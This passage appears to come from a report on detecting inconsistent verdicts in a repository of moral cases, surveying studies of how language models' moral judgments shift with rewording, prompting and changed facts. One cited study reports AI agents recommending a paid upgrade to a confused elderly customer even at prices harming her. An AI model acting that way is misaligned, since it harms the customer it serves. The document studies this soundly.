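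The team also tested a small model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. When they reworded a randomly chosen fact in a case, the prediction rarely changed. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped, as did 7 per cent of the "violation" predictions. Random rewording can therefore make a model look much more consistent than it is. For case 1, rewording the sentence about blackmail would be a better test than rewording the one about the phone.

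In a third experiment, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast the probability of future events, wording each question in several ways. For 12.5 per cent of the questions, its estimates differed by more than 0.2. They then told the model to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Its probabilities for events and their opposites then summed much closer to 1, but the share of questions with large differences between wordings rose to 17.3 per cent, so a model that passes one consistency check may well fail another. Telling GPT-4 to restate each question in a standard form before answering didn't help either, partly because it restated different wordings differently.

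Fluri and colleagues assume that each question has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it. Borderline moral cases, such as Marmor's exaggerating teacher, may not have one. If they don't, a change in the model's verdict when a case is reworded shows only that the verdict depended on the wording.

### SaGE, an early score for moral consistency

*SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first automatic scores of this kind for moral questions. The score is now mainly of historical interest, but the way it combines embeddings and rules of thumb shows the weakness of both. It is computed in five steps.

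1. Take a moral question. The team used 10,000 from the Moral Integrity Corpus.
2. A language model writes five paraphrases, and a filter keeps those that preserve the meaning but change the wording.
3. The model under test answers each paraphrase.
4. A language model states the rule of thumb behind each answer.
5. An embedding model converts the rules into embeddings, and a formula scores how close together they are.

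The formula treats the rules as points in a network and the distances between them as links. A version of it that behaves sensibly is:

> score = 1 − D × H / log n

n is the number of rules, and D is the average distance between two rules, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. H is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is rule i's share of the total distance. H reaches its maximum, log n, when all the shares are equal.

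Suppose a model answers three versions of case 1. Two answers yield the rule "It is okay to read your child's messages to protect him", and the third yields the same rule with "not okay". If the negated rule has a similarity of 0.9 to the other two, the distances are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, so D is 0.067. The shares are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which makes H / log 3 equal to 0.946. The score is then 1 − 0.067 × 0.946 = 0.94, although the model reversed its verdict. A model that approves all three times, but in such different words that every pair of rules has a similarity of 0.6, scores only 0.6. The embedding model in SaGE had some training on NLI data, which may help it separate a rule from its negation, but the formula cannot correct for negations it misses.

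The formula printed in *SaGE* differs from the one above and cannot be right. It uses similarities instead of distances and lacks a minus sign, so three identical rules score 2.5 when they should score 1. Restoring the minus sign changes the score to −0.5. *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the same work, uses distances, and its formula gives 1 for identical rules. It doesn't divide by log n, though, so a large set of dissimilar rules can score below zero. The version above combines the early paper's distances with the later paper's division. Both papers report scores of 0.641 and 0.681 for the answers of two GPT models, so the team probably used the same calculation throughout. But the early paper gives the higher score to GPT-4 and the later one gives it to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is unclear which model was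 more consistent.

To validate the score, the team asked people whether pairs of answers to 500 of the questions were equivalent in meaning. SaGE applied to the rules of thumb had a correlation of 0.592 with these ratings, modestly higher than the 0.527 for BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity between texts. Equivalence of meaning is an imperfect target, though, because two answers can give the same verdict for different reasons. The scores also need a baseline. In the early version, the paraphrased questions themselves scored only 0.860, so answers as similar to each other as the questions were would still score well below 1.

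A still useful experiment in SaGE varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Raising it made answers less consistent when the same question was asked five times, but made almost no difference across five paraphrases. Fluri and colleagues similarly found that randomness accounted for less than 20 per cent of the large differences between forecasts. In both experiments, rewording a question changed the answers much more than repeating it did.

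### Eleven versions of 2,939 dilemmas

A much larger test compares verdicts directly, which avoids the problems with embeddings. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven variants of each post:

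- Three surface edits remove a minor sentence, change a trivial detail such as the weather, or add an irrelevant sentence.
- Two changes of viewpoint retell the story without the forum's jargon, either in the first person or in the third person, with the narrator as "the main person".
- Six persuasion cues add or replace a remark that favours one side, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

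Four models then chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information. Each model judged every original post three times, and its most common verdict on each post became the reference. A variant counted as a flip if the model's verdict on it differed from the reference, and the flip rate is the share of variants that flipped. The models made 129,156 judgments of the variants.

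| Model | Surface edits | Viewpoint | Persuasion cues | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

The noise floor is the share of original posts on which a model did not give the same verdict in all three runs.

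In a repository that records only "acceptable" or "wrong", only some flips would be conflicts. In 42 per cent of the flips, the narrator's blame didn't change, for example when the verdict moved from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is". The other 58 per cent changed whether the narrator was to blame. That share was 28 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 78 per cent for Qwen.

Some persuasion cues had the opposite of their intended effect. Saying that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of "narrator at fault" verdicts by 4.3 percentage points, but the share also rose, by 1.9 points, when the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong. In one post, the narrator questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him when "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced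 his closing question about whether he was at fault.

Verdicts flipped most often where blame was unclear. Those blaming the other party flipped in 8.9 per cent of cases, while those blaming no one flipped far more often, though the paper reports two different figures for them, 30 and 54 per cent. An older study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), found a similar pattern by topic, with models more consistent about Thanksgiving than about euthanasia.

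A maintainer can find many of these fragile verdicts by giving the model the same case repeatedly, without writing any variants. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the original posts through each model 15 times, and the posts on which a model's verdicts varied most also tended to be those whose verdicts flipped most often when the text was edited. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, so repetition is a useful first filter but will miss some verdicts that change only when the wording does.

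### Flips and the noise floor

A flip rate means little without the noise floor, which is how often the verdict changes when the model is asked about the same text again. If 7.5 per cent of verdicts change after an edit, but 5 per cent would have changed without it, then about two in three flips have nothing to do with the edit, and a single flip can't be attributed to either cause. Flips within the noise floor are therefore weak evidence that a model responds to wording.

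Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits lies largely within the noise floor. Their comparison is too lenient because the noise floor counts a post if any of three runs disagrees with the others, so there are several chances to find disagreement. A flip is counted only when one new run differs from the most common verdict of three runs.

The size of this mismatch is easy to calculate when only two verdicts are possible. If a model gives its less common verdict with probability q, three runs fail to agree with probability 3q(1 − q). With q = 0.1, three runs fail to agree 27 per cent of the time, but a fourth run on the same text differs from the majority of the first three only 12 per cent of the time. The second figure rises from about one third of the first when q is close to zero to two thirds when q is one half. A fair noise floor for the four models together would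 therefore be roughly 3 to 5.5 per cent rather than 8.3.

The 7.5 per cent for surface edits is above that range, and GPT-4.1's rate of 7.3 per cent is well above even the published floor of 3.9 per cent. So trivial edits probably change some verdicts, though only a few in a hundred. The effect of viewpoint is far above the floor on either calculation.

A model that randomly changes its verdict on an unchanged text will still create conflicts in a repository if it judges each case only once. Taking the most common verdict from several runs reduces these conflicts, but it doesn't help when a model consistently gives opposite verdicts to two wordings of the same case.

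### Changing the way of asking

A model can also judge the same case differently when the tester changes how they ask about it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested three such changes on 100 unedited posts. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, rather than after it, changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system message, where developers put standing instructions for a model, changed 22.5 per cent. Sending the post with no instructions changed 55 per cent, and the models mostly gave sympathetic advice. On the wider sample of 1,200 texts, which also included variants, the models without instructions blamed the narrator alone in 9 per cent of cases, down from 38 per cent.

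Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how the question is asked affects the verdict more than anything in the story. Their figures exaggerate the difference, partly because they chose posts so that four verdicts appeared equally often. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, which is the most stable verdict. The sample therefore over-represents fragile verdicts, and an ordinary sample would have lower flip rates and a lower noise floor. The 55 per cent figure is also uncertain because a language model had to sort free-form advice into the five verdicts. In a validation sample that favoured ambiguous answers, the model matched one human rater on 47.5 per cent of items and the other on 55.9 per cent. It did much better at deciding whether an answer blamed the narrator.

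Moving the instructions changed 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts, ten times its noise floor, and a balanced sample seems unlikely to explain a gap of that size. The printed instructions also differ slightly in wording between the two conditions, so position may not be the whole cause. Only 11 per cent of Claude 3.7's verdicts changed. A maintainer who improves the prompt halfway through building a repository may therefore create conflicts between old and new cases that come from the prompt rather than the cases themselves. Storing the exact prompt and model version with each verdict makes such conflicts much easier to recognize.

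Letting the models reason at length before answering made their verdicts only slightly more consistent. The share of texts on which Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under all three structured ways of asking rose from 67.8 to 69.2 per cent, and DeepSeek's share rose from 58.6 to 61.3 per cent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, several generations before those in use at the end of 2026. They also differ widely from one another, so their flip rates may not hold for a newer model. The test is easy to repeat on whichever model a repository uses.

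### Contradictions in modal logic

Flip rates require fixed labels, but Nokhiz and colleagues tried to detect inconsistency in free-form answers by translating them into modal logic, a formal language that can express what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. They wrote four scenarios, such as lying to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. For each scenario, they wrote a set of three prompts in the spirit of each of three schools of ethics: deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters answered each prompt once. Gemini and human annotators translated the answers into formulas, and the team checked the three answers in each set for contradictions.

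The paper's headline contradiction rate of up to 78 per cent comes from a single scenario under a single school, the dementia lie under deontology, where 7 of 9 pairs were contradictory. Across all scenarios, schools and models, the paper's tables add up to 19 contradictory pairs out of 108, or about 18 per cent. Each model has three pairs in each set, so a single contradiction changes its rate by 33 percentage points. Each prompt also got only one answer, so these rates can't be compared with how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated.

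The translation step raises further doubts. For the dementia scenario, all three answers from the GPT model lean towards allowing the lie. The contradictions are about what Kant's ethics implies. Two answers say that a strict duty of truthfulness forbids the lie, while the third says that Kantian ethics can permit it when the patient has lost much of her autonomy. Someone asking what to do would get much the same advice each time, though a philosopher might well object to the inconsistency.

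The contradictions in Llama's answers are weaker still. Llama wrote in one answer that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, and in another that it depends on motivations and the mother's needs. These statements are compatible in ordinary English, but the team translated "depends on" as "if and only if", which turned two loose lists of considerations into conflicting definitions of moral correctness.

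A more convincing example is the scenario in which a hospital director can fund either care for ten dying children or a clinic that would save fifty adults a year. Llama wrote in one answer that funding the children's wing disregards the inherent value of human life, and in another that it respects the children's dignity and worth. These judgments of the same act conflict, but comparing labels could miss the conflict if neither answer ended in a clear verdict. Formal translation is useful for finding such conflicts, but someone needs to check each reported contradiction against the original sentences.

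### Are the variants really equivalent?

All of these checks assume that the change between two versions of a scenario should not affect the verdict. If it should, a different verdict may be correct, and the check raises a false alarm.

The assumption is weakest in the prompts from Nokhiz and colleagues. One prompt describes lying to the mother as a violation of a universal duty to tell the truth, and ends with "Is this morally correct?" Another describes telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect her, and ends with the same question. The prompts contain arguments for opposite sides, and "this" refers to lying in the first and to telling the truth in the second. A model can still answer consistently, but the test measures resistance to one-sided arguments more than sensitivity to phrasing.

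When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed a story's viewpoint, they also changed the wording of the prompt. For the original posts, they asked whether the narrator was "the asshole" and offered the forum's own labels. For the first-person versions, they used "at fault" or "in the wrong" instead. For the third-person version, they still asked about "the asshole", but the labels were about fault. A person can be at fault for a misunderstanding without being an asshole. Some of the 24.3 per cent may therefore come from the changed wording, especially as the same study shows how sensitive the models are to instructions. Isolating the effect of viewpoint would require the same neutral question and labels for every version.

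The two researchers acknowledge that scenarios with added persuasion cues are not meant to be fully equivalent to the originals. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" may be rhetorical, but it also describes the narrator's past behaviour, which a careful judge might reasonably consider. The 10.8 per cent flip rate therefore includes both justified and unjustified changes of verdict.

A few surface edits also went wrong, though they seem the safest kind. In a post about body image, Gemini removed the sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight as non-essential, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the variants and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. They agreed on which variants had such changes no more often than chance would predict. The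 flip rate for surface edits was only 7.5 per cent, so unintended changes on this scale could account for a good part of the flips above the noise floor.

So the tester, like someone comparing two stored cases, has to decide whether any difference between them could justify different verdicts. This is easier here because the tester knows what was supposed to change and can compare the texts line by line. The tester also needs to check only the variants whose verdict changed. That happens with about 75 in every thousand surface edits, and asking for each verdict several times first would remove many of those.

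## Testing whether verdicts change when a relevant fact changes

A judge that called every case "wrong" would have a flip rate of zero on any test that changes only the wording, but its verdicts would be useless. Cases 2 and 6 may be a small example of this fault, since both were judged "wrong" even though the son in case 6 had asked his mother to read his messages. Neither a search for opposed verdicts nor the a fortiori rule flags this pair, because the verdicts agree.

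A practical test is to take one case, change a fact that should matter, and check whether the judge's verdict changes. Listing similar cases with the same verdict would not help much, because a repository of a thousand cases split evenly between two verdicts has 249,500 pairs with matching verdicts, and most of those verdicts probably ought to match.

### Contrast pairs and directional checks

A contrast pair is two versions of a case that differ in one morally relevant fact, with everything else held fixed. A directional check adds a prediction about which way the verdict should move:

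> If x′ differs from x only by a fact that favours "acceptable", then f(x′) must be more favourable than f(x).

Here f is the judge, which can be a person, a panel or a language model. For cases 2 and 6, the prediction is that the son's request makes reading the messages more acceptable.

If the only labels are "wrong" and "acceptable", the verdict changes only when the request counts for enough to make the act acceptable, and someone could reasonably think that prying with permission is still wrong, only less so. Ratings are more informative, since a rise from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale already shows that the request affected the judgment. If a language model gives only labels, a maintainer can run each version twenty times and compare how often it answers "acceptable". An increase from zero to nine would show that the request had some effect. If all forty answers are "wrong", the request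 may have had no effect, or too little to change the label. Adding a third version with a stronger form of the same fact can help to distinguish these possibilities.

### Graded series of variants

Feng and colleagues' method for expanding a repository already produces such series. GPT-4 receives a starter case, one of the experts' key dimensions and a step size n, which controls how many variants it writes and how finely they are spaced. For the mobile game company, they use the dimension "ad providers' data collection practices" with n = 3. The ad providers collect no data in the first variant, collect data but keep it to themselves in the second, and share it with the company in the third. Crowd workers can then edit the text or adjust the dimension and step size, which lets them remove nonsensical details.

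This step is meant to cover more situations, so the variants need some work before they can serve as a test. GPT-4 rewrote the whole case each time, so the wording varies. The owner runs a "popular" company in the first variant, a "successful" one in the second and a "prominent" one in the third, and the closing question changes as well. Nobody has stated which way the verdicts should move, and some dimensions, such as where the company operates, have no natural order.

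*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) uses more controlled series to test nine language models acting as agents. In one of its three scenarios, a support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it because of the cost. The price rises over five levels, from an insignificant fee to half the customer's monthly pension. At each level, the model judged five wordings 100 times each. So many runs were necessary because wording alone shifted some models' rates by up to 99 percentage points at a single level. A series with one text per step, like the one for the game company, can't separate the effect of the fact from that of the wording.

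The team calls a series monotonic if the verdict stays constant or moves in only one direction. They score monotonicity by dividing the net change between the first and last levels by the total movement along the way, with a correction for chance. The table shows the score, without the correction, for four invented series.

| Series | How often the agent recommends the upgrade, levels 1 to 5 | Net change | Total movement | Score |
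|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with price | 90, 85, 40, 10, 5% | 85 | 85 | 1 |
| Turns back | 90, 60, 20, 5, 40% | 50 | 120 | 0.42 |
| Never moves | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90% | 0 | 0 | 1 (by definition) |
| Rises with price | 5, 10, 40, 85, 90% | 85 | 85 | 1 |

The score catches only the second series. An agent that ignores the price gets full marks, and so does one that becomes more willing to sell as the price rises. Libert and colleagues designed the score this way because they wanted a test that doesn't assume what the right verdict is. A directional check would also reject the last two series, but it requires an assumption about the right verdict.

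Verdicts that moved back and forth were fairly rare, with only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scoring below 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 per cent of runs at the lowest price and 2 per cent at the highest. GPT-5.4's rate fell until level 4, then rose at level 5, where the harm was greatest. The rates for Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly changed with the price. Such insensitivity is hard to defend, because an upgrade that might help a customer at a trivial price plainly harms one who has to give up half a pension for it.

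The team also added facts that settled each dilemma, so that everyone affected and everyone in authority favoured the same option. These versions are close to directional checks with an undisputed answer. In a scenario about a financial company's data policy, the legal team reports errors in the internal documents, and the customer would rather read the policy online. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose to give details from those documents. Across all settled versions of that scenario, it chose the agreed option in about 72 per cent of runs, while GPT-5.4 chose it every time.

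### Two test sets from 2022

Contrast pairs for moral judgment predate these models. In *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority*, Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022) inverted norms from Moral Stories, a collection that pairs each norm with one action that follows it and one that breaks it, and left the actions unchanged. If "It's rude to laugh at others" becomes "It's nice to laugh at others", the two actions should swap labels. A language model wrote the inverted norms, and human annotators accepted about 95 per cent of a sample of 200, rejecting, for example, "It is ambitious to ignore someone after a one-night stand."

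Kiehne and colleagues trained seven small models on the original norms. The models labelled 78 to 94 per cent of actions correctly under those norms, but only 19 to 46 per cent under the inverted ones, where guessing would score 50. The smallest model scored 78.0 and 22.1 per cent, which add up to almost exactly 100, as they would for a model that uses only the action. The best model scored 94.2 and 45.5 per cent, so it must have used the norm at least some of the time.

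Retraining on the original norms, the inverted ones and a neutral set ("It's okay to …") largely fixed the problem. The five retrained models got 65 to 88 per cent right on the inverted norms and lost a few points on the originals. In the first round of training, they probably never needed to read the norm, because they could predict the answer from the action alone. A judge trained on a repository whose verdicts all reflect the same values could learn the same shortcut.

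MoralExceptQA, from *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022), varies the facts instead. It contains 148 short cases, assembled from psychology experiments, about whether someone may break one of three rules: no jumping the queue, no interfering with other people's property, and no "cannonballing" into the pool at a summer camp. The cases differ in whether the act defeats the purpose of the rule, and in who benefits or suffers and by how much.

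In the property cases, a stranger wants a man called Hank to do something to his neighbour's property. The offer rises from 100 dollars to a million, and in the most extreme version the stranger threatens to kill Hank's son. The damage varies separately, from a repainted mailbox to broken windows, so one can change either feature while holding the other fixed. 3 per cent of people thought it acceptable for Hank to break all the windows for 100 dollars, but 87 per cent thought it acceptable for him to paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save his son. In the queue cases, about 5 per cent would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours jump the queue, and 88 per cent would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order first.

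These percentages show the direction and size of each expected change. Jin and colleagues then reduced each percentage to one of two labels, according to whether most people would allow the exception. This discards much of the information, since a fact that raised approval from 5 to 45 per cent would not change the label. A prompt that took a language model through steps of moral reasoning predicted the labels better than seven existing models, by 6.2 per cent on the F1 score. The models are long out of date, but the cases and human answers are still useful.

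### Contrast pairs in 2025 and 2026

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of verdicts that stay the same when they should change. The researchers changed a few words, sometimes just one letter, in each of 30 moral scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. Then 374 people rated either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four language models rated both sets.

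| Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him → to "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all 30 scenarios, people's average ratings shifted by 2.20 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, and the other three models' by 0.75 to 1.25. In the last row, GPT-4o-mini rated the cat and rat versions differently, but a test with only two labels would have recorded "unethical" for both.

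Some of the altered scenarios are absurd, such as closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito" or rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. A model might treat these as typos and rate what the writer probably meant, despite instructions that strange wording was intentional. Puzzled people may also rate such items closer to zero, which would inflate the human figure. Neither explanation applies to the prisoner scenario, because both versions make sense.

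Larger models seem to do much better, at least on short cases. In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) made 200 small edits to cases from ETHICS, an established collection of moral judgments. Half of the edits should reverse the verdict, such as replacing shampoo with sugar in "put shampoo in her coffee", and half should not change it. A model that judged every original correctly but never changed its verdict would lose 50 percentage points of accuracy on the edited versions. With the three prompts that suited it best, GPT-4.1 lost only about 2 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 4 to 5.

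These prompts are the most favourable, and the single accuracy figure combines missed changes with needless ones. More elaborate prompting gave worse results. Two methods that had the model deliberate in several stages failed on a case in which someone lights a cigarette when getting out of a taxi instead of when getting in.

Some changes to a case shift the verdict even though it is unclear whether they should. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, wrote 585 variations on 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. Some variations spell out the benefits of breaking it, some describe the victims' suffering vividly, and some replace strangers with family. Averaged across 22 models, most shifts made a verdict in favor of breaking the rule 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, opinions shifted by similar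 amounts, but people responded most to family ties, while most models responded most to the stated benefits. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily react to the changes as people did.

This suggests that a maintainer should not assume a judge with a good record on ordinary cases will respond to a decisive fact. However, a larger shift is not necessarily better. "Terrified screams" may only emphasise suffering that the original dilemma already implied, and moral theories disagree about whether people may favour their own family. Sauter and Schirmer leave open which of these sensitivities a model should have.

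### Deciding which facts should matter

All these tests are limited to facts that someone already believes matter. A directional check can reveal that a judge ignored the son's request, but only if someone first thought to vary the request.

The importance of a fact may also depend on the rest of the case. In one of the pool cases, the camp bans cannonballing because splashes would ruin nearby art. A small girl makes a big splash when she jumps but never a loud noise, and 32 per cent of people would let her cannonball. Her quietness would surely count for more if the rule were meant to prevent noise. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant details to their cases as distractions, choosing ones that could matter morally in other circumstances. Sauter and Schirmer changed one factor at a time, so their results don't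 show how the factors interact.

A language model that chooses which facts to change may miss the morally relevant ones. In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and Guyot, 2025), several models were significantly worse than people at identifying the morally relevant features of scenarios full of irrelevant detail. The 2026 study is more encouraging, since eight newer models named much the same features with and without distractions. But this shows only that the models were consistent, and they could still have consistently left out the fact that should decide a case.

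One reply is to use changes whose direction of effect on the verdict is hard to dispute. Libert and colleagues restrict their series to a single quantity, such as the price of the upgrade, so that nobody has to weigh one kind of reason against another. Kiehne and colleagues derive the expected label from the stated norm, which requires logic but no moral insight. Both approaches leave out many facts that matter, including the son's request.

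For those facts, a maintainer can ask several people which way they expect the verdict to change before anyone sees the verdicts. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, did this for pairs of short phrases, such as "comforting" and "mocking" a crying child. Five annotators, who saw no model output, chose the better version and said what kind of standard the difference involved, for example morality or etiquette. The team kept a pair only if at least four annotators chose the intended version and at least four named the intended kind of standard, which left 227 of 242 pairs. The team set this rule before collecting any ratings and looked at no model results until the list of pairs was final.

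The order of these steps matters because people who already know the verdicts can easily find a reason to defend them. Requiring only that four out of five people agree on the direction would be a weak filter, since five people guessing at random would pass 19 per cent of pairs. But Liga and colleagues' annotators were clearly not guessing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.98 on which version was better and 0.74 on the kind of standard involved, so people can apparently agree on a direction without fully agreeing on the reason.

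This procedure also partly addresses the worry about context. The annotators compare two complete versions, so they need to decide only whether the fact matters given the other details described. Their answer may not apply to the next case, so a maintainer has to ask again. For cases 2 and 6, five people would read both descriptions without the verdicts and say which act is more acceptable, or that there is no difference. If at least four choose case 6, a maintainer should review the matching verdicts.

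Annotators can all make the same mistake, though, and discarding the pairs on which people disagree skews the set towards obvious ones. Even obvious pairs can show that a model judges poorly. Liga and colleagues tested 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and set aside every pair on which a model did not clearly prefer the better version. For one combination of model and prompt, this removed 23 of the 80 moral pairs.

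## How the choice of similarity metric decides what counts as a conflict

Two maintainers can search the same repository and get different lists of conflicts because they measure similarity differently. For example, only case 1 of the six family cases is "acceptable", so five pairs have opposed verdicts. Pairs 1–4 and 1–5 are conflicts, pairs 1–2 and 1–6 are not, and pair 1–3 is a conflict if a diary is relevantly like a phone.

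### The six cases under four standards

The table below compares general text embeddings, embeddings trained on moral content, a count of shared features, and the a fortiori rule.

The scores for general embeddings are invented, but they follow the pattern described earlier, in which changing a few words lowers the score less than rewording the whole text.

The scores for moral embeddings are illustrative too. Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, trained an embedding model on tweets with moral labels. The scores are based on the assumption that this model would represent cases 1, 3, 4 and 5 as about care, case 2 as about betrayal and case 6 as having no moral content. Each score is the average similarity between test tweets with the labels assumed for the two cases.

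The shared-feature score is the number of features two cases have in common, divided by the number of distinct features across both. It uses the same lists of reasons as the a fortiori rule. Cases 1 and 5 share two features (private writing and signs of blackmail) out of three, so they score 0.67.

| Pair | General embeddings (τ = 0.8) | Moral embeddings (τ = 0.5) | Shared features (τ = 0.8) | A fortiori rule |
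|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, a justified distinction | 0.90, reported | 0.20 | 0.33 | not reported |
| 1–3, a conflict if a diary is like a phone | 0.70 | 0.75, reported | 1.00, reported | reported |
| 1–4, a conflict | 0.88, reported | 0.75, reported | 1.00, reported | reported |
| 1–5, a conflict | 0.94, reported | 0.75, reported | 0.67 | reported |
| 1–6, a justified distinction | 0.82, reported | 0.30 | 0.25 | not reported |

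Only pair 1–4 appears on all four lists. General embeddings do worst, with false alarms for 1–2 and 1–6 and a missed conflict for 1–3. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Lowering it to 0.65 finds all three conflicts but keeps both false alarms, and in a large repository it would also include many unrelated pairs. Raising it to 0.92 removes both false alarms but leaves only 1–5, missing even 1–4, the clearest conflict.

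The shared-feature score misses the conflict between cases 1 and 5 because it counts the threat to the son's life as just another difference. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would fix this, but it would also let in pairs that don't conflict. Suppose that in another case the mother has signs of blackmail but has promised her son never to read his messages, and the verdict is "wrong". The promise is a reason against reading, so it may well justify the different verdict, whereas the threat to life makes "wrong" harder to defend. Both cases share two features out of three with case 1, so both score 0.67, because the score doesn't reflect which side a feature supports. The a fortiori rule takes this into account, so it reports case 5 but not the case with the promise.

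Moral embeddings give the right list here, but partly by luck. Suppose a father locks his son in his room to keep him away from a dangerous friend, and the verdict is "wrong". If the model classifies this as another case about care, its similarity to case 1 will also be about 0.75, although reading someone's messages and locking him up are very different acts.

### What a moral embedding places close together

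Park and colleagues based their labels on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgments to five concerns, each with a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. Their data were 35,108 tweets on subjects such as the 2016 US election, the MeToo movement and Hurricane Sandy. Three to eight people had labelled each tweet, and the tweet kept the labels that a majority of them chose.

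Training used the usual method of moving matching texts closer together and others further apart. Two tweets matched if they had the same labels. In half of the training data, the non-matching tweet came from the opposite side of the same concern, for example a tweet about care paired with one about harm. In the other half, it came from a different concern.

Tweets formed visible clusters for the ten labels only in the embedding model that the team trained with those labels. An off-the-shelf model and a model trained on the same tweets without labels showed no such clusters. In the model trained with labels, two tweets about care that were held back from training had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.28 for care and harm and 0.08 for care and cheating. When the team used this model to sort words from a moral dictionary into ten clusters, 71 per cent of the words matched the most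 common label in their cluster, compared with 56 per cent for the off-the-shelf model.

Some of the closeness came from the subjects of the tweets. Care and purity had a similarity of 0.50, apparently because the word "god" often appeared in both, particularly in tweets about hurricane relief. Betrayal and subversion were also close and shared words like "Obama" and "protest". Similarly, in a repository about families, a model might treat "school" or "divorce" as a moral feature.

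A more serious problem for conflict detection is that the trained model separates virtues from vices most clearly. It places care closer to purity than to harm, although care and harm belong to the same moral concern. If one description says a mother "watched over" her son's messages and another says she "spied on" them, the model may place the first among the virtues and the second among the vices. The two cases would then be far apart because the people who described them had already judged them differently. Park and colleagues tested only tweets and single words, so it is unknown how often this would happen in a repository of cases with verdicts.

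### Whether language models can find the relevant features

The last two columns of the table require a list of the morally relevant features of every case. A person can write these lists by hand for six cases, but a language model would probably have to write them for thousands, and its lists would then determine which conflicts the search can find.

*Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. Only 23 tested what the survey calls moral sensitivity, the ability to tell which facts of a situation matter, and some of those did so indirectly. With one possible exception, every paper used short, tidy cases whose authors had already picked out the relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and grading it on the rest.

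That criticism is weaker for a case repository, whose contents are also short and tidy, so results on such cases may carry over quite well. But the people who write the cases have already chosen which facts to include, and no model can extract a fact they left out.

Models from 2024 and early 2025 were already good at identifying the morally relevant features of cases with few irrelevant details. In the first of two experiments in *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues took 12 published moral scenarios and asked 590 people to compare answers in pairs. Four of six models were significantly better than lay people at identifying the relevant features, and none was significantly worse. The results imply that GPT-4o, the best model, would win only about 58 per cent of comparisons with the human answer. But the human answers were stronger than average, because the researchers had chosen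 the best of four to six for each scenario. The poor results mentioned earlier came from the second experiment, which included many irrelevant details.

Kilov and colleagues (2026), who found newer models to be much steadier, added a short emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history to each of 1,000 generated cases. They then compared the features a model listed for each case with and without the addition, using a fixed embedding model and a similarity threshold, so their result also depends on a similarity metric. If the embedding barely reflects negation, "the son agreed" and "the son had not agreed" could count as the same feature.

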